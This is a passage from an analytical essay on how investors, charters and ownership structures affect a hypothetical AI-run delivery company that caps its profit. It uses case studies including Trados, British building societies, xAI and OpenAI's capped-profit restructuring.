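Gompers and colleagues asked investors how willing they were to negotiate each term, on a scale from −100 (not at all flexible) to 100 (extremely flexible). Liquidation preferences scored −29, board control −17, redemption rights 4, and dividends 28, the highest score. A bounded company would naturally reward its investors through dividends, so Northport would be offering venture capitalists the term they care about least.

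Investors can also replace the founder. The survey paper cites research by Baker and Gompers, who found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public. Replacing founders has become less common. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why have venture capitalists become so founder friendly* reports that founders now keep the top job for longer and more often control their boards, and that some funds have promised never to remove them.

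That may not help a founder with a bounded goal, for reasons Broughman and Wansley (2023) explain in *Risk-Seeking Governance*. A fund can spread its bets, while a founder has nearly everything in one company and is reluctant to gamble it. In their account, investors implicitly offer the founder some early cash, a secure job if the company struggles and a soft landing if it fails, in return for pursuing a high-risk strategy. Northport's founders might refuse to stake $85 million on a 7.5% chance. They might accept if the fund first bought $10 million of their shares, because they would keep that money whatever happened.

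CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) notes that tensions tend to multiply with each financing round, including among preferred holders themselves. An early investor who paid a low price may welcome a sale that only returns a later investor's money.

### The sale of Trados

The *Trados* case shows what can happen when investors lose hope of rapid growth. The main facts here come from *In re Trados Shareholders Litigation* (2013), a summary by Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that defended the directors. Trados, which made translation software, raised venture capital in 2000 to grow towards a stock market listing. The venture funds received preferred stock and put representatives on the board. Trados never listed, and in July 2005 a rival, SDL, bought it for $60 million.

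The preferred holders received $52.2 million. The remaining $7.8 million went to executives under a bonus plan that rewarded them for completing a sale, and the common stockholders got nothing. Without the bonus plan, the common stock would have received $2.1 million, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013). A common stockholder sued, arguing that the directors had a duty to keep Trados independent and try to make the common stock worth something.

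Laster heard this case too. He applied the entire fairness test, which craigslist's share issue had failed, because most of the directors were not independent (Delaware Litigation, *Preferred shareholders received all funds from sale*, 2013). The directors won even though they had not followed a fair process, as Wimberly (2014) points out in *Venture Capital and Private Equity and the "Entire Fairness" Test*. Laster found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so zero was a fair price for it.

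The preferred stock in *Trados* carried an 8% dividend that accumulated if unpaid, and Laster did not think the company could grow fast enough to overtake what it owed. This term is especially risky for a bounded company. If Northport issued $50 million of such stock and let unpaid dividends compound at 8%, the preferred holders' claim would reach $100 million, the value of the whole company, in nine years.

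With only $15 million of preferred stock, Northport's common stock would be worth about $85 million, and a sale that left common stockholders with nothing would almost certainly fail Laster's test. A sale of the whole company for $120 million would probably pass, because every shareholder would gain. The ruling therefore gives some protection to founders' money in a bounded company, but it does not protect the company's bounded goals.

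### Whether venture-backed companies grow more

If venture funds need growth, the companies they finance should grow larger than similar companies without venture capital. In *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, Puri and Zarutskie (2012) compared matched companies over 25 years of data and found that the venture-backed ones did grow larger, whether they failed or succeeded. They were no more profitable than the others by the time their investors sold out.

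This fits the fund arithmetic well, since a buyer will pay for size and future prospects even before a company makes much profit. But venture-backed companies were also less likely to fail, mainly because fewer of them failed in the first years after getting the money. Northport's 92.5% chance of ending up worthless is therefore much worse than the typical result of taking venture capital.

Matching cannot fully separate funds' effects on companies from their choice of companies, because a fund may pick founders who already wanted to grow. Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, built a model in which start-ups choose among venture capital, wealthy individuals and banks according to their potential for growth. In the model fitted to American data, venture capitalists' advice accounted for about 22% of the growth of the companies they backed.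 That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it implies that most of the growth came from other things, such as the money itself or the kind of company that seeks it.

Most companies never face this choice. Gompers and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400 American companies receives venture capital. Even ambitious companies can manage without it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Catalini, Guzman and Stern studied nearly all registered American businesses and found that most stock market listings and acquisitions involve companies with no venture backing.

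An AI-run company may find it harder to stay out of this market, because investors will compare it with other AI start-ups. The payments company Stripe reported in early 2025 that the leading AI companies among its customers had reached $5 million in annual sales in about 24 months, compared with 37 months for an earlier group of software companies. In benchmarks that the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners published later that year, the fastest group of AI start-ups had about $40 million in annual recurring revenue after one year of sales and $125 million after two. A second group had about $3 million after one year and roughly quadrupled that in the next.

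Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, and both were describing successful businesses, so these figures are weak evidence about the ordinary AI start-up. They do show what a fund could hope for elsewhere, whereas Northport's profit next year would still be $10 million even if its AI systems ran its vans superbly.

### Rivals that sell below cost

A bounded company that never takes venture money can still suffer if a competitor does. Wansley and Weinstein argue that some start-ups use venture capital to sell below cost until their rivals give up. In the traditional version of this strategy, the company then raises its prices and earns back its losses. Venture investors can make money without waiting for that, by selling their shares to someone who believes that the profits will come.

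Uber is their main example. It raised about $24 billion from private investors and used the money to subsidize cheap fares and high pay for drivers. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed its shares in 2019, and did not report a profitable quarter until 2023. In New York, app-based companies' share of the combined taxi market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020.

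WeWork, which rented out shared offices, shows how the strategy can make money for some investors and lose it for others. The owner of a small competitor, Blankspaces, said he had been scraping by on $550 a month per desk until WeWork arrived and he had to cut his price to $450 and then $350. WeWork lost $1.69 billion in 2018 and had to abandon its planned stock market listing the next year. SoftBank, which had put in more than $20 billion, lost most of it. The venture firm Benchmark, an early investor, had already sold enough shares to make about 15 times its money.

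Wansley and Weinstein chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot show how common the practice is. Intent is also hard to prove. A new marketplace often has to subsidize its first users, because neither drivers nor riders will join without the other. Wansley and Weinstein accept that a start-up may begin with that innocent reason and drift into the other one. The strategy also doesn't always work. The scooter company Bird flooded cities with cheap scooters, but Lime had venture money too and charged even less.

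The rival's intent makes little difference to a bounded company. Suppose Northport has $100 million of sales and $90 million of costs. If a subsidized competitor forced it to cut prices by 10%, its profit would disappear. American antitrust law would probably not help, because a court would require proof that the competitor was likely to recover its losses later, and plaintiffs almost never provide it. Northport would need either enough cash to outlast its rival's investors or customers with a reason to stay.

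### Slower kinds of finance

A revenue-based loan suits a bounded company better than venture capital does. The lender advances money and takes a fixed percentage of sales until it has received an agreed multiple of the loan. If Northport borrowed $15 million for its vans and paid 5% of its $100 million in annual sales, it would repay an agreed $22.5 million in four and a half years, giving the lender a return of roughly 17% a year. Faster growth would bring repayment sooner but wouldn't increase the total, so the lender has little reason to want the company to take risks to expand.

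Such a loan would be difficult for Northport because payments depend on sales, not profit. The company keeps only $10 of every $100 it takes in, and the lender would get $5 of that. Until Northport repaid the loan, it could not both pay the lender and earn its owners $10 million a year. These loans work best for businesses with high margins, such as software companies, so a delivery company might do better with an ordinary bank loan secured on its vans.

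In 2015, the venture capitalist Bryce Roberts started Indie.vc, an attempt to build a whole fund around slower growth. It was for founders who wanted a profitable business and did not want to keep raising money. Under its later terms, a company could use part of its revenue to buy back most of the fund's stake for a total of three times the original investment. If the company instead sold itself or raised venture capital, the fund kept its stake and shared in the gain.

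Roberts announced in March 2021 that Indie.vc would make no new investments. He said that founders liked the model but that the institutions that invest in funds had not shared their enthusiasm. The repayment terms help to explain why. Even if every company repaid three times what the fund had invested in it, the fund would fall short of the 3.5 times that venture firms advertise. It could reach that figure only if some of its companies were sold at high prices, which is what ordinary venture funds hope for.

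Company failures did not cause Indie.vc to close. Most of its companies wanted to keep growing, but more slowly and out of their own profits. One small fund is weak evidence, but its history suggests that founders should consider the institutions that invest in a fund as well as its manager. A manager who sincerely supports a bounded goal may still be unable to raise the next fund.

### Whether capital markets select maximizers

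Some economists have made the broader claim that companies cannot survive unless they maximize profit. In the best-known version, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that companies that behave as if they were maximizing returns will prosper and attract the resources to expand, while others will lose resources and survive only with outside help. If he was right, Northport's bound would fail whatever its investors and directors wanted.

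Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which nearly the opposite happens. A company starts with some capital. Its earnings vary randomly around an average, and each period its manager decides how much to pay out and how much to keep. If the capital runs out, the company fails. They define profit as the expected total of all future payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

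A manager who maximizes this total pays out nothing while the company's capital is below a certain level. She immediately pays out anything above that level, because additional capital would earn less inside the company than it is worth to investors now. Since the company's reserve never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses will use it up, and the company is almost certain to fail eventually.

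A company that pays out a fixed amount, smaller than its average earnings, can last forever. In the simplest version of the model, its chance of doing so is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where m is average annual earnings, w is the annual payout, y is the starting capital and s is the variance of annual earnings. Suppose Northport earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million, pays out $8 million and starts with a reserve of $10 million. In millions of dollars, the exponent is −2 × 2 × 10/25 = −1.6, and the chance of surviving forever is about 80%. With a reserve of $20 million it is about 96%.

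Such a company also has to attract investors to get started. Dutta and Radner assume that some companies are more productive than others. Suppose investors demand $1.10 of expected payouts for every dollar they invest, and a company could generate $1.50 by maximizing profit. It can give up as much as 40 cents and still get funded. Some of these companies will use that freedom in ways that let them survive. As new companies keep arriving, the survivors accumulate while the maximizers fail, so in the long run maximizers make up a negligible share of all companies.

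The result depends on several assumptions:

- Extra capital brings smaller and smaller returns, and no investment is free of risk.
- A company that runs out of capital cannot raise more. Dutta and Radner argue that allowing costly refinancing would not change much.
- Investors care only about average payouts, not about risk, and all of them discount the future at the same rate.
- Competitors cannot instantly copy the most productive companies. If they could, no investor would fund a company that fell short of maximum profit.
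- Nobody can take the company over, and companies do not compete for customers.

The last of these matters most to a bounded company, because it removes both the bidder who would lift Northport's bound and the subsidized rival who would undercut its prices. Models with different assumptions can favor maximizers. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model, companies reinvest their earnings, so the most profitable grow fastest and come to dominate. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, includes companies with market power and still finds that maximizers need not survive best. A company may give up some profit in a way that hurts its maximizing competitors even more, much as Uber did with the taxi companies.

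Dutta and Radner's model is a good argument against the view that markets must eliminate every company with a goal other than maximizing profit, but it is less encouraging about Northport. If Northport pays out its entire $10 million every year, m equals w and its chance of surviving forever is zero, the same as a maximizer's. To have any chance of surviving forever, it has to keep some of its earnings, and if it does survive, its reserve grows without limit. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that a company with too much capital might attract a takeover. Northport's owners would need to decide how large a reserve is enough, and accept that any fixed limit on it leaves some risk of failure.

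## Charters and ownership structures that protect a goal

Founders can protect a bound by making it harder to vote away or by reducing what anyone would gain from removing it. Most legal protections affect only the votes, so Northport would still be worth $50 million more, on average, without its bound.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in the charter | Expansion by managers or directors alone | A sale of the shares to someone who will repeal it | The board and a majority of the shares, unless the charter sets a higher vote |
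| Delaware public benefit corporation | Claims that directors must put shareholders' money first | Endless growth, or a sale to a buyer who drops the status | The board and a majority of the shares |
| Founders' majority stake | Bids and activist campaigns | The founders' death, retirement or change of mind | The founders |
| Dual-class shares | Bids and activist campaigns, even if the founders own little stock | The founders' death, retirement or change of mind | The founders, or an expiry date in the charter |
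| Foundation ownership | Bids, activist campaigns and sales by heirs | Growth that the foundation itself wants | In Denmark, the foundation's board with official consent |
| Purpose trust | Bids, activist campaigns and sales by heirs | The trustees' reading of the purpose | The trustees or a court, within the trust's terms |
| UK community interest company | Large payouts and conversion to an ordinary company | Growth, because the dividend cap is a percentage of profit | The government, by changing the rules |

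### Purpose clauses and public benefit status

Northport's founders could add a clause to its charter that limits the company to delivering parcels in one region. Under Delaware law, any shareholder could then ask a court to stop it from opening a depot elsewhere. The founders could also raise the vote needed to repeal the clause to, say, 80% of the shares, so that anyone with just over 20% could block repeal. The higher vote should cover mergers too, because a bare majority could otherwise merge Northport into a company whose charter has no such clause.

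A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to people other than its shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of everyone the company materially affects. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Northport could name affordable local delivery as its benefit. The balancing duty has no exception for a sale, so Northport's directors could probably choose a $110 million offer from a bidder who would stay in the region over a $120 million offer from one who would leave.

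Public benefit corporation status doesn't bound a company's goal, because the company can keep delivering its public benefit in new regions. The status is also hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a town that lost its cheap deliveries could not sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of stock in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance the public benefit with other interests. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require wider disclosure.

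In 2020, Delaware made the status easier to drop. Until then, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares to adopt or drop it, and shareholders who objected could ask a court to set a fair price for their stock. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that amendments signed on July 16 ended both rules. The law firm WSGR links lower barriers to the form's growing popularity. But dropping the status now also takes only an ordinary majority, so a shareholder with 40% of Northport, who could have blocked the change in 2019, could not do so today.

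### Control by founders

A founder with more than half the votes can refuse any bid and outvote any activist fund. Craigslist's two early owners kept its ads free this way. However, the founder has to keep a lot of stock. If Northport's founders keep 51%, they can sell shares worth at most $49 million.

Dual-class shares reduce that cost by giving the founders more votes per share. Suppose the founders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founders own a fraction f of all the shares, they have a majority when 10f > 1 − f, so f must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. Northport's founders could then sell almost $91 million of stock and still control the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with less than 15% of its shares under a similar arrangement.

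Neither arrangement protects the bound from the founders themselves. At a bid of $120 million, founders with 51% would gain $10.2 million by selling, while founders with 9.1% would gain about $1.8 million. The smaller stake reduces the temptation to sell, unless the bidder offers extra for the votes. The friendly sales in Morck and colleagues' sample suggest that retirement may be a bigger danger than greed. Many charters convert a founder's high-vote shares into ordinary shares when the founder dies or sells them.

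### Foundations and purpose trusts

A foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy or inherit it. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the Danish brewer Carlsberg, left his brewery to a foundation. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses that foundation's board. Another Danish foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares and 77% of its votes. The board of a Danish foundation needs official consent to change the charter.

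Both foundations have kept control of their companies but have not limited their growth. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own at least 51% of the company's shares, which limited how much new stock the brewer could issue. In 2007 it got permission to own as little as about 25% of the shares, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation used its votes to install a new chair and new directors after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. A foundation can want growth as much as any other shareholder, so Northport's foundation would need the bound written into its own charter.

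The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as others. This challenges the view that companies need profit-seeking owners to run well. However, founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded, so some of these companies might have lasted just as long under other owners. Research by Thomsen and Henry Hansmann suggests that the arrangement works well only if the foundation's board is reasonably separate from the company's managers.

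The Danish model would be hard for an American founder to copy. Since 1969, federal tax law has generally stopped a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A 2018 exception lets a foundation own all of the voting stock if it receives all the profits for charity.

Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company Patagonia in 2022. They put all of its voting stock, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to a nonprofit that funds environmental work and receives the profit Patagonia does not reinvest. This separates the votes from nearly all of the money. If Northport copied it, the trust's stake would be worth $2 million under the bounded plan and $3 million on average under expansion, and the trustees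 could not keep the difference. However, members of the Chouinard family and their advisers still oversee Patagonia's trust, and the company's stated purpose, to save the planet, sets no point at which the company could stop.

### Limits on payouts

In Britain, founders who want a limit on payouts that shareholders cannot vote to remove can form a community interest company, an option available since 2005. The company must satisfy a regulator that it works for the benefit of a community. It may pay private shareholders no more than 35% of its distributable profits in total. If it closes, they get back only what they paid for their shares, and anything left over must go to a charity or a similar body. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company.

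Because the dividend cap is a percentage, it reduces what shareholders gain from growth but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose Northport's shareholders could receive only 35% of its profits. Their claim would be worth $35 million under the bounded plan and an average of $52.5 million under expansion, so they would still want to expand. A limit in dollars would remove that incentive. If Northport could never pay out more than $10 million a year, a successful expansion would leave the shares worth $100 million instead of $2 billion, and a 7.5% chance of that is worth $7.5 million.

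The British government has already loosened the rules for the benefit of investors. It originally capped the dividend on each share as well, but raised that limit in 2010 and abolished it in 2014. A later government can relax limits that an earlier one set in law, which is how building societies lost a much older set of limits.

### How British building societies gave up their limits

A building society takes in savings and lends the money for homes, and its savers and borrowers own it. The first opened in Birmingham in 1775. The earliest societies had fully bounded goals. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) describes how members paid in regularly, built houses together and allocated them by lottery. When every member had a house, they shared out any surplus and closed the society. From 1845, permanent societies also took money from savers who did not want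 a house, and these societies had no natural end.

Until 1986, a building society's only legal purpose was to raise money from its members and lend it to members against property. Each member had one vote, regardless of savings. Members who wanted to close a healthy society and divide its reserves needed either a document signed by three-quarters of the membership, holding two-thirds of the shares, or a three-quarters vote followed by a court-supervised winding-up. Savers could withdraw their deposits at any time, but in practice they could not reach the reserves. By the mid-1990s the societies had built up about £16 billion in reserves, much of it from the business of earlier members. Reserves help a bounded company survive, as in Dutta and Radner's model, but these had also given members a financial reason to vote to share them out.

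The Building Societies Act 1986 let members vote to turn their society into a shareholder-owned company. Parliament wanted societies to be able to diversify and compete with banks. Conversion needed the support of three-quarters of the savers who voted and more than half of the borrowers who voted, along with a minimum turnout among savers. People in the industry expected at most a handful of societies to try it.

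The Act also tried to discourage people from joining a society just before it converted. Only those who had been members for at least two years could be given priority over other subscribers for shares. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to newer members as well. A court allowed this, ruling that the restriction did not stop newer members from getting shares ahead of the general public. After Abbey National became a bank in 1989, anyone with £100 to open an account had a reason to join a society that might convert next.

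The high voting threshold mattered little when members would receive a payout for converting. Treanor (1997) reported in *Green light for pounds 12bn Halifax stock flotation* that 5.15 million savers at Halifax, the largest society, voted to convert, with 110,000 against, a 98% majority. The average payout was £1,300. Three years earlier, Halifax's chairman had said he was convinced of the benefits of mutual ownership. The Independent estimated that conversions in 1997 would give about 12 million people more than £20 billion in shares and cash. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1998), a speaker said that windfalls were threatening the mutual ownership that let members vote for them.

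Managers had their own reasons to favour conversion. The chief executive of Cheltenham & Gloucester stood to receive share options worth four times his salary when Lloyds Bank bought the society. A society that converted also got five years of legal protection from hostile takeovers. But Cook and colleagues cite a calculation that, for a typical mortgage payer, higher interest costs outweighed the windfall after about four years.

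Managers started every conversion until 1999, when short-term investors known as carpetbaggers forced a vote at Bradford & Bingley against its board's advice. About 62% of voters favored conversion, which fell short of the legal requirement, and 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted the society to stay mutual. The board began the conversion anyway. Members had expected about £2,000 each on average, but the shares they received were worth about £610 at the end of the first day's trading.

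Several societies said that they were converting to raise capital more easily. Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK* summarizes a 2004 report in which a parliamentary group accepted that this was the main cause. Cook and colleagues doubted this explanation because the societies that converted had more capital than those that did not, and all of them aimed to reduce their capital ratios afterward. A company short of capital would be unlikely to do that, so their doubts seem justified. In *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, Stephens (2001) concluded from case studies of each conversion that some societies had converted in the hope of staying independent.

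None of the ten demutualised building societies managed it. Six became listed banks, and the results shown here come from the *List of demutualised building societies* kept by the BSA, the trade association.

| Society | Became a listed bank | How it lost its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | July 1989 | Santander bought it in November 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | April 1997 | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
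| Halifax | June 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001, and Lloyds took over the combined bank in January 2009 |
| Woolwich | July 1997 | Barclays bought it in October 2000 |
| Northern Rock | October 1997 | The government nationalized it in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | December 2000 | In September 2008 the government nationalized its mortgages and its savings business went to Santander |

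The other four societies were taken over directly by a bank or by a society that had already converted, so their members knew they were giving up independence. Woolwich and Abbey National sold themselves in ordinary times. Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, Alliance & Leicester and the merged bank that included Halifax all failed or agreed to a takeover in 2008, which is better evidence that conversion itself was dangerous. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, compared converted societies with mutual ones and with large banks from 1987 to 2007, and found that the converted societies took on riskier funding and lending while their capital weakened. When wholesale lenders (banks and money markets) pulled back in the financial crisis, the converted societies could not replace all of that money. A mutual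 society must raise at least half of its funds from its members, which limits this risk. However, mutual status did not guarantee independence. Britannia, whose members had voted to stay mutual, became part of the Co-operative's financial business in 2009.

No building society has converted since 2000. The most effective defense was probably to require new members to assign any future windfall to charity, as Nationwide did from November 1997 and many other societies did too. Carpetbaggers could still join and vote, but they could no longer profit from a conversion. Shiwakoti and colleagues give this as one reason conversions ended, and add that most of the remaining societies were too small to become independent banks.

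### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Elon Musk formed his artificial intelligence company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the Delaware form, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. xAI gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI. It did not announce the change, whereas the building societies' members had held public votes.

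xAI had not produced the annual reports on its social and environmental effects that Nevada requires, according to a CNBC investigation relayed in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year after xAI dropped its public benefit status, Musk's lawyer was still describing it as a public benefit corporation.

Nevada's voting rule is stricter than Delaware's. The Nevada Revised Statutes require a company that wants to end its benefit status to win two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally cannot vote. Such a rule protects the company's goal only if more than a third of some class objects. Investors in a fast-growing AI company had little reason to object, and nobody outside the company had a vote.

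CNBC also noted that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center a month after dropping the status, and that promised pollution controls had not appeared. The old status might not have prevented this, since directors who must balance several interests can still choose to run the turbines. xAI also never had a bounded purpose. The case mainly shows that a company can drop the status with little notice to the public. Musk's SpaceX has since bought xAI.

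### Protection for bad managers

Anything that protects a company's goal from outsiders can also protect bad managers. Hart and Zingales recognize this drawback of restricting takeovers, even though they worry about amoral drift. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), law professor Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that a founder's special talent tends to fade while the founder remains in control. Their example was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while others fought in court over whether he was mentally competent. They wanted dual-class structures to expire after a set period unless the other shareholders voted to keep them.

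Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell (2009) also studied six provisions that entrench managers, including staggered boards and poison pills, and found that companies with more of them had lower market values relative to their assets. This does not prove that the provisions lowered the values, because weak companies may be more likely to adopt them.

Research on mutual ownership is divided. Shiwakoti and colleagues cite a study by Cole and Mehran, who found that American savings banks performed better after they had converted from mutual ownership and the limits on who could own them had expired. According to MPA, a mortgage trade publication, Northern Rock's spokesperson told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2006, "It is clear that mutual status does not encourage efficiency." The government had to nationalize Northern Rock less than two years later. That does not refute Cole and Mehran,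 but it suggests that a few years of strong profits are a poor test of which form of ownership works better.

A bounded goal makes some bad management easier to see, because anyone with Northport's accounts can check whether it earned $10 million. It is harder to tell whether its managers wasted another $5 million that could have gone into lower prices or better pay. If Northport maximized profit, its shareholders would lose that money and have a reason to look for it. Under the bounded goal, the loss would fall on customers and drivers, who have no vote.

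Someone else therefore has to watch the managers. Cook and colleagues describe research on American life insurers by Mayers and others, who found that mutual insurers used more outside directors than shareholder-owned ones did. Mutuals with more outside directors also spent less on expenses such as salaries and rent, while outside directors made no clear difference at shareholder-owned insurers. Northport could use more outside directors and let its customers call for a new board if profit stays below $10 million for three years in a row. That would put the managers' jobs at risk without letting a buyer remove the bound.

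### A combination for Northport

Northport's founders could most easily protect the company's goal by keeping 51% of the shares and adopting public benefit status. A bidder could not get control without their consent, and a minority investor could not outvote them. They could raise up to $49 million by selling shares, or almost $91 million if their own shares carried ten votes each. But they could undo the arrangement themselves, as could any heirs who inherited their votes.

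If the founders also want to prevent themselves from changing the goal later, they should put all the voting shares in a purpose trust that they cannot revoke and whose trustees they cannot remove. The trust's terms and the company's charter should both specify the region, the $10 million target and the ban on expansion. All other shares should be non-voting and pay a dividend fixed in dollars. A bidder would then have no votes to buy, and an investor would have a claim much like a lender's and would lose from expansion. The company should also give no investor the right to force a redemption or a sale, because either could push the trustees into a deal they do not want.

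Northport could still finance its $15 million of new vans this way. At a 10% dividend, non-voting preferred shares would take $1.5 million a year from its $10 million profit. Some insurers or pension funds might accept that, but a venture fund would not. Northport would have more difficulty after a bad year, when it might need money quickly and could not offer new investors a share of any later success. It would have to keep a larger reserve, borrow on poor terms or shrink. The founders could keep non-voting shares worth about $85 million, but they would give up their part of any $120 million bid, along with the chance of $2 billion.

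An arrangement this rigid also needs some room for change. If prices rise 3% a year, $10 million in 20 years will buy what about $5.5 million buys now. The trustees should be able to raise the target in line with a published price index, but need a court's approval for anything more. They would gain nothing from a sale, but they would also have little reason to pay close attention. The founders could let local councils and customers appoint some of the trustees, and give both groups the right to sue if the trustees approve a depot outside the region.

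## What happened to the limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike the AI-run firm Northport, OpenAI and Anthropic are run by people. Neither has a bounded goal, but they are relevant here because each tried to restrain its investors while raising enormous sums from them. OpenAI limited investors' returns and dropped that limit after six years. Anthropic limits investors' control of the company, and it kept a revised version of that limit when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

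### OpenAI's return cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing, more than donors would give. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant stakes to employees, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later investors could expect a lower cap. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

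The caps limited the profit investors could claim, but not OpenAI's growth. They even gave the nonprofit a reason to favor growth, since it would collect any profit beyond them.

Estimates of how soon the cap would matter differed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applied the 100-times figure to Microsoft's $13 billion investment and got a cap of $1.3 trillion. On that estimate, OpenAI would have to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap cost Microsoft anything. Press reports in early 2023 gave much lower limits of about $92 billion in profit for Microsoft and $150 billion for the other venture investors. Those limits would have mattered fairly soon, because investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion by October 2025. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about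 four years.

### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do it, and because a nonprofit has no shareholders, nobody could sue them for failing to maximize share value. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which promised them all jobs. One of the four directors, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

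The *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains this with the idea of a "superstakeholder," an employee or supplier who has a large stake in a company's future profit and also provides something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can vote against it or sell, while a superstakeholder can also stop the work. In Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift, the pressure toward profit comes from shareholders who sell to a bidder. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against pressure from shareholders but not from their own staff and suppliers.

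OpenAI's employees had money at stake. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of buying employees' shares and considering whether to value their own stakes at zero. In February 2024, employees sold shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Stock worth $1 million at the old price would have been worth about $2.8 million. Microsoft had a share in OpenAI's profits and supplied its servers. Altman had told an interviewer that losing those servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

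*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents this as speculation, and the facts fit other explanations too. The directors told the staff very little about their reasons, and many employees trusted Altman. Employees might have threatened to resign for either reason even if they owned no stock, and there is no otherwise identical company without employee stock to compare. Still, the episode shows that a board with full legal power can lose to employees who can quit together.

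It is also unclear how far the directors were defending the mission. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve it. But in March 2024 OpenAI summarized a review by an outside law firm, which concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. If that is right, the episode is weaker evidence about missions and profit than most retellings suggest.

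Northport could largely avoid creating superstakeholders. Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks rarely lend to them, but Northport earns a steady profit and can pay its software supplier in dollars. If it gave the supplier a tenth of its shares, the supplier would gain $5 million on average if the bound were removed, and could threaten to switch off the system that runs the vans.

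### How OpenAI gave up the cap

Investors funded OpenAI on the condition that it remove the cap. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not become a conventional for-profit within two years. That December it announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would get a large block of shares but would no longer control the company. OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares.

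In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This is an example of the financing contract, one of the four ways to change Northport's mandate. The possible loss of $20 billion gave OpenAI's directors a reason to restructure without anyone having to buy the company or outvote them.

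In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It would still remove the caps and give investors and employees ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. This argument is slightly odd, because if competition keeps profits modest, a high cap never takes effect. Investors presumably pressed for its removal because they thought OpenAI might earn enough to reach it.

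OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also kept several powers and rights:

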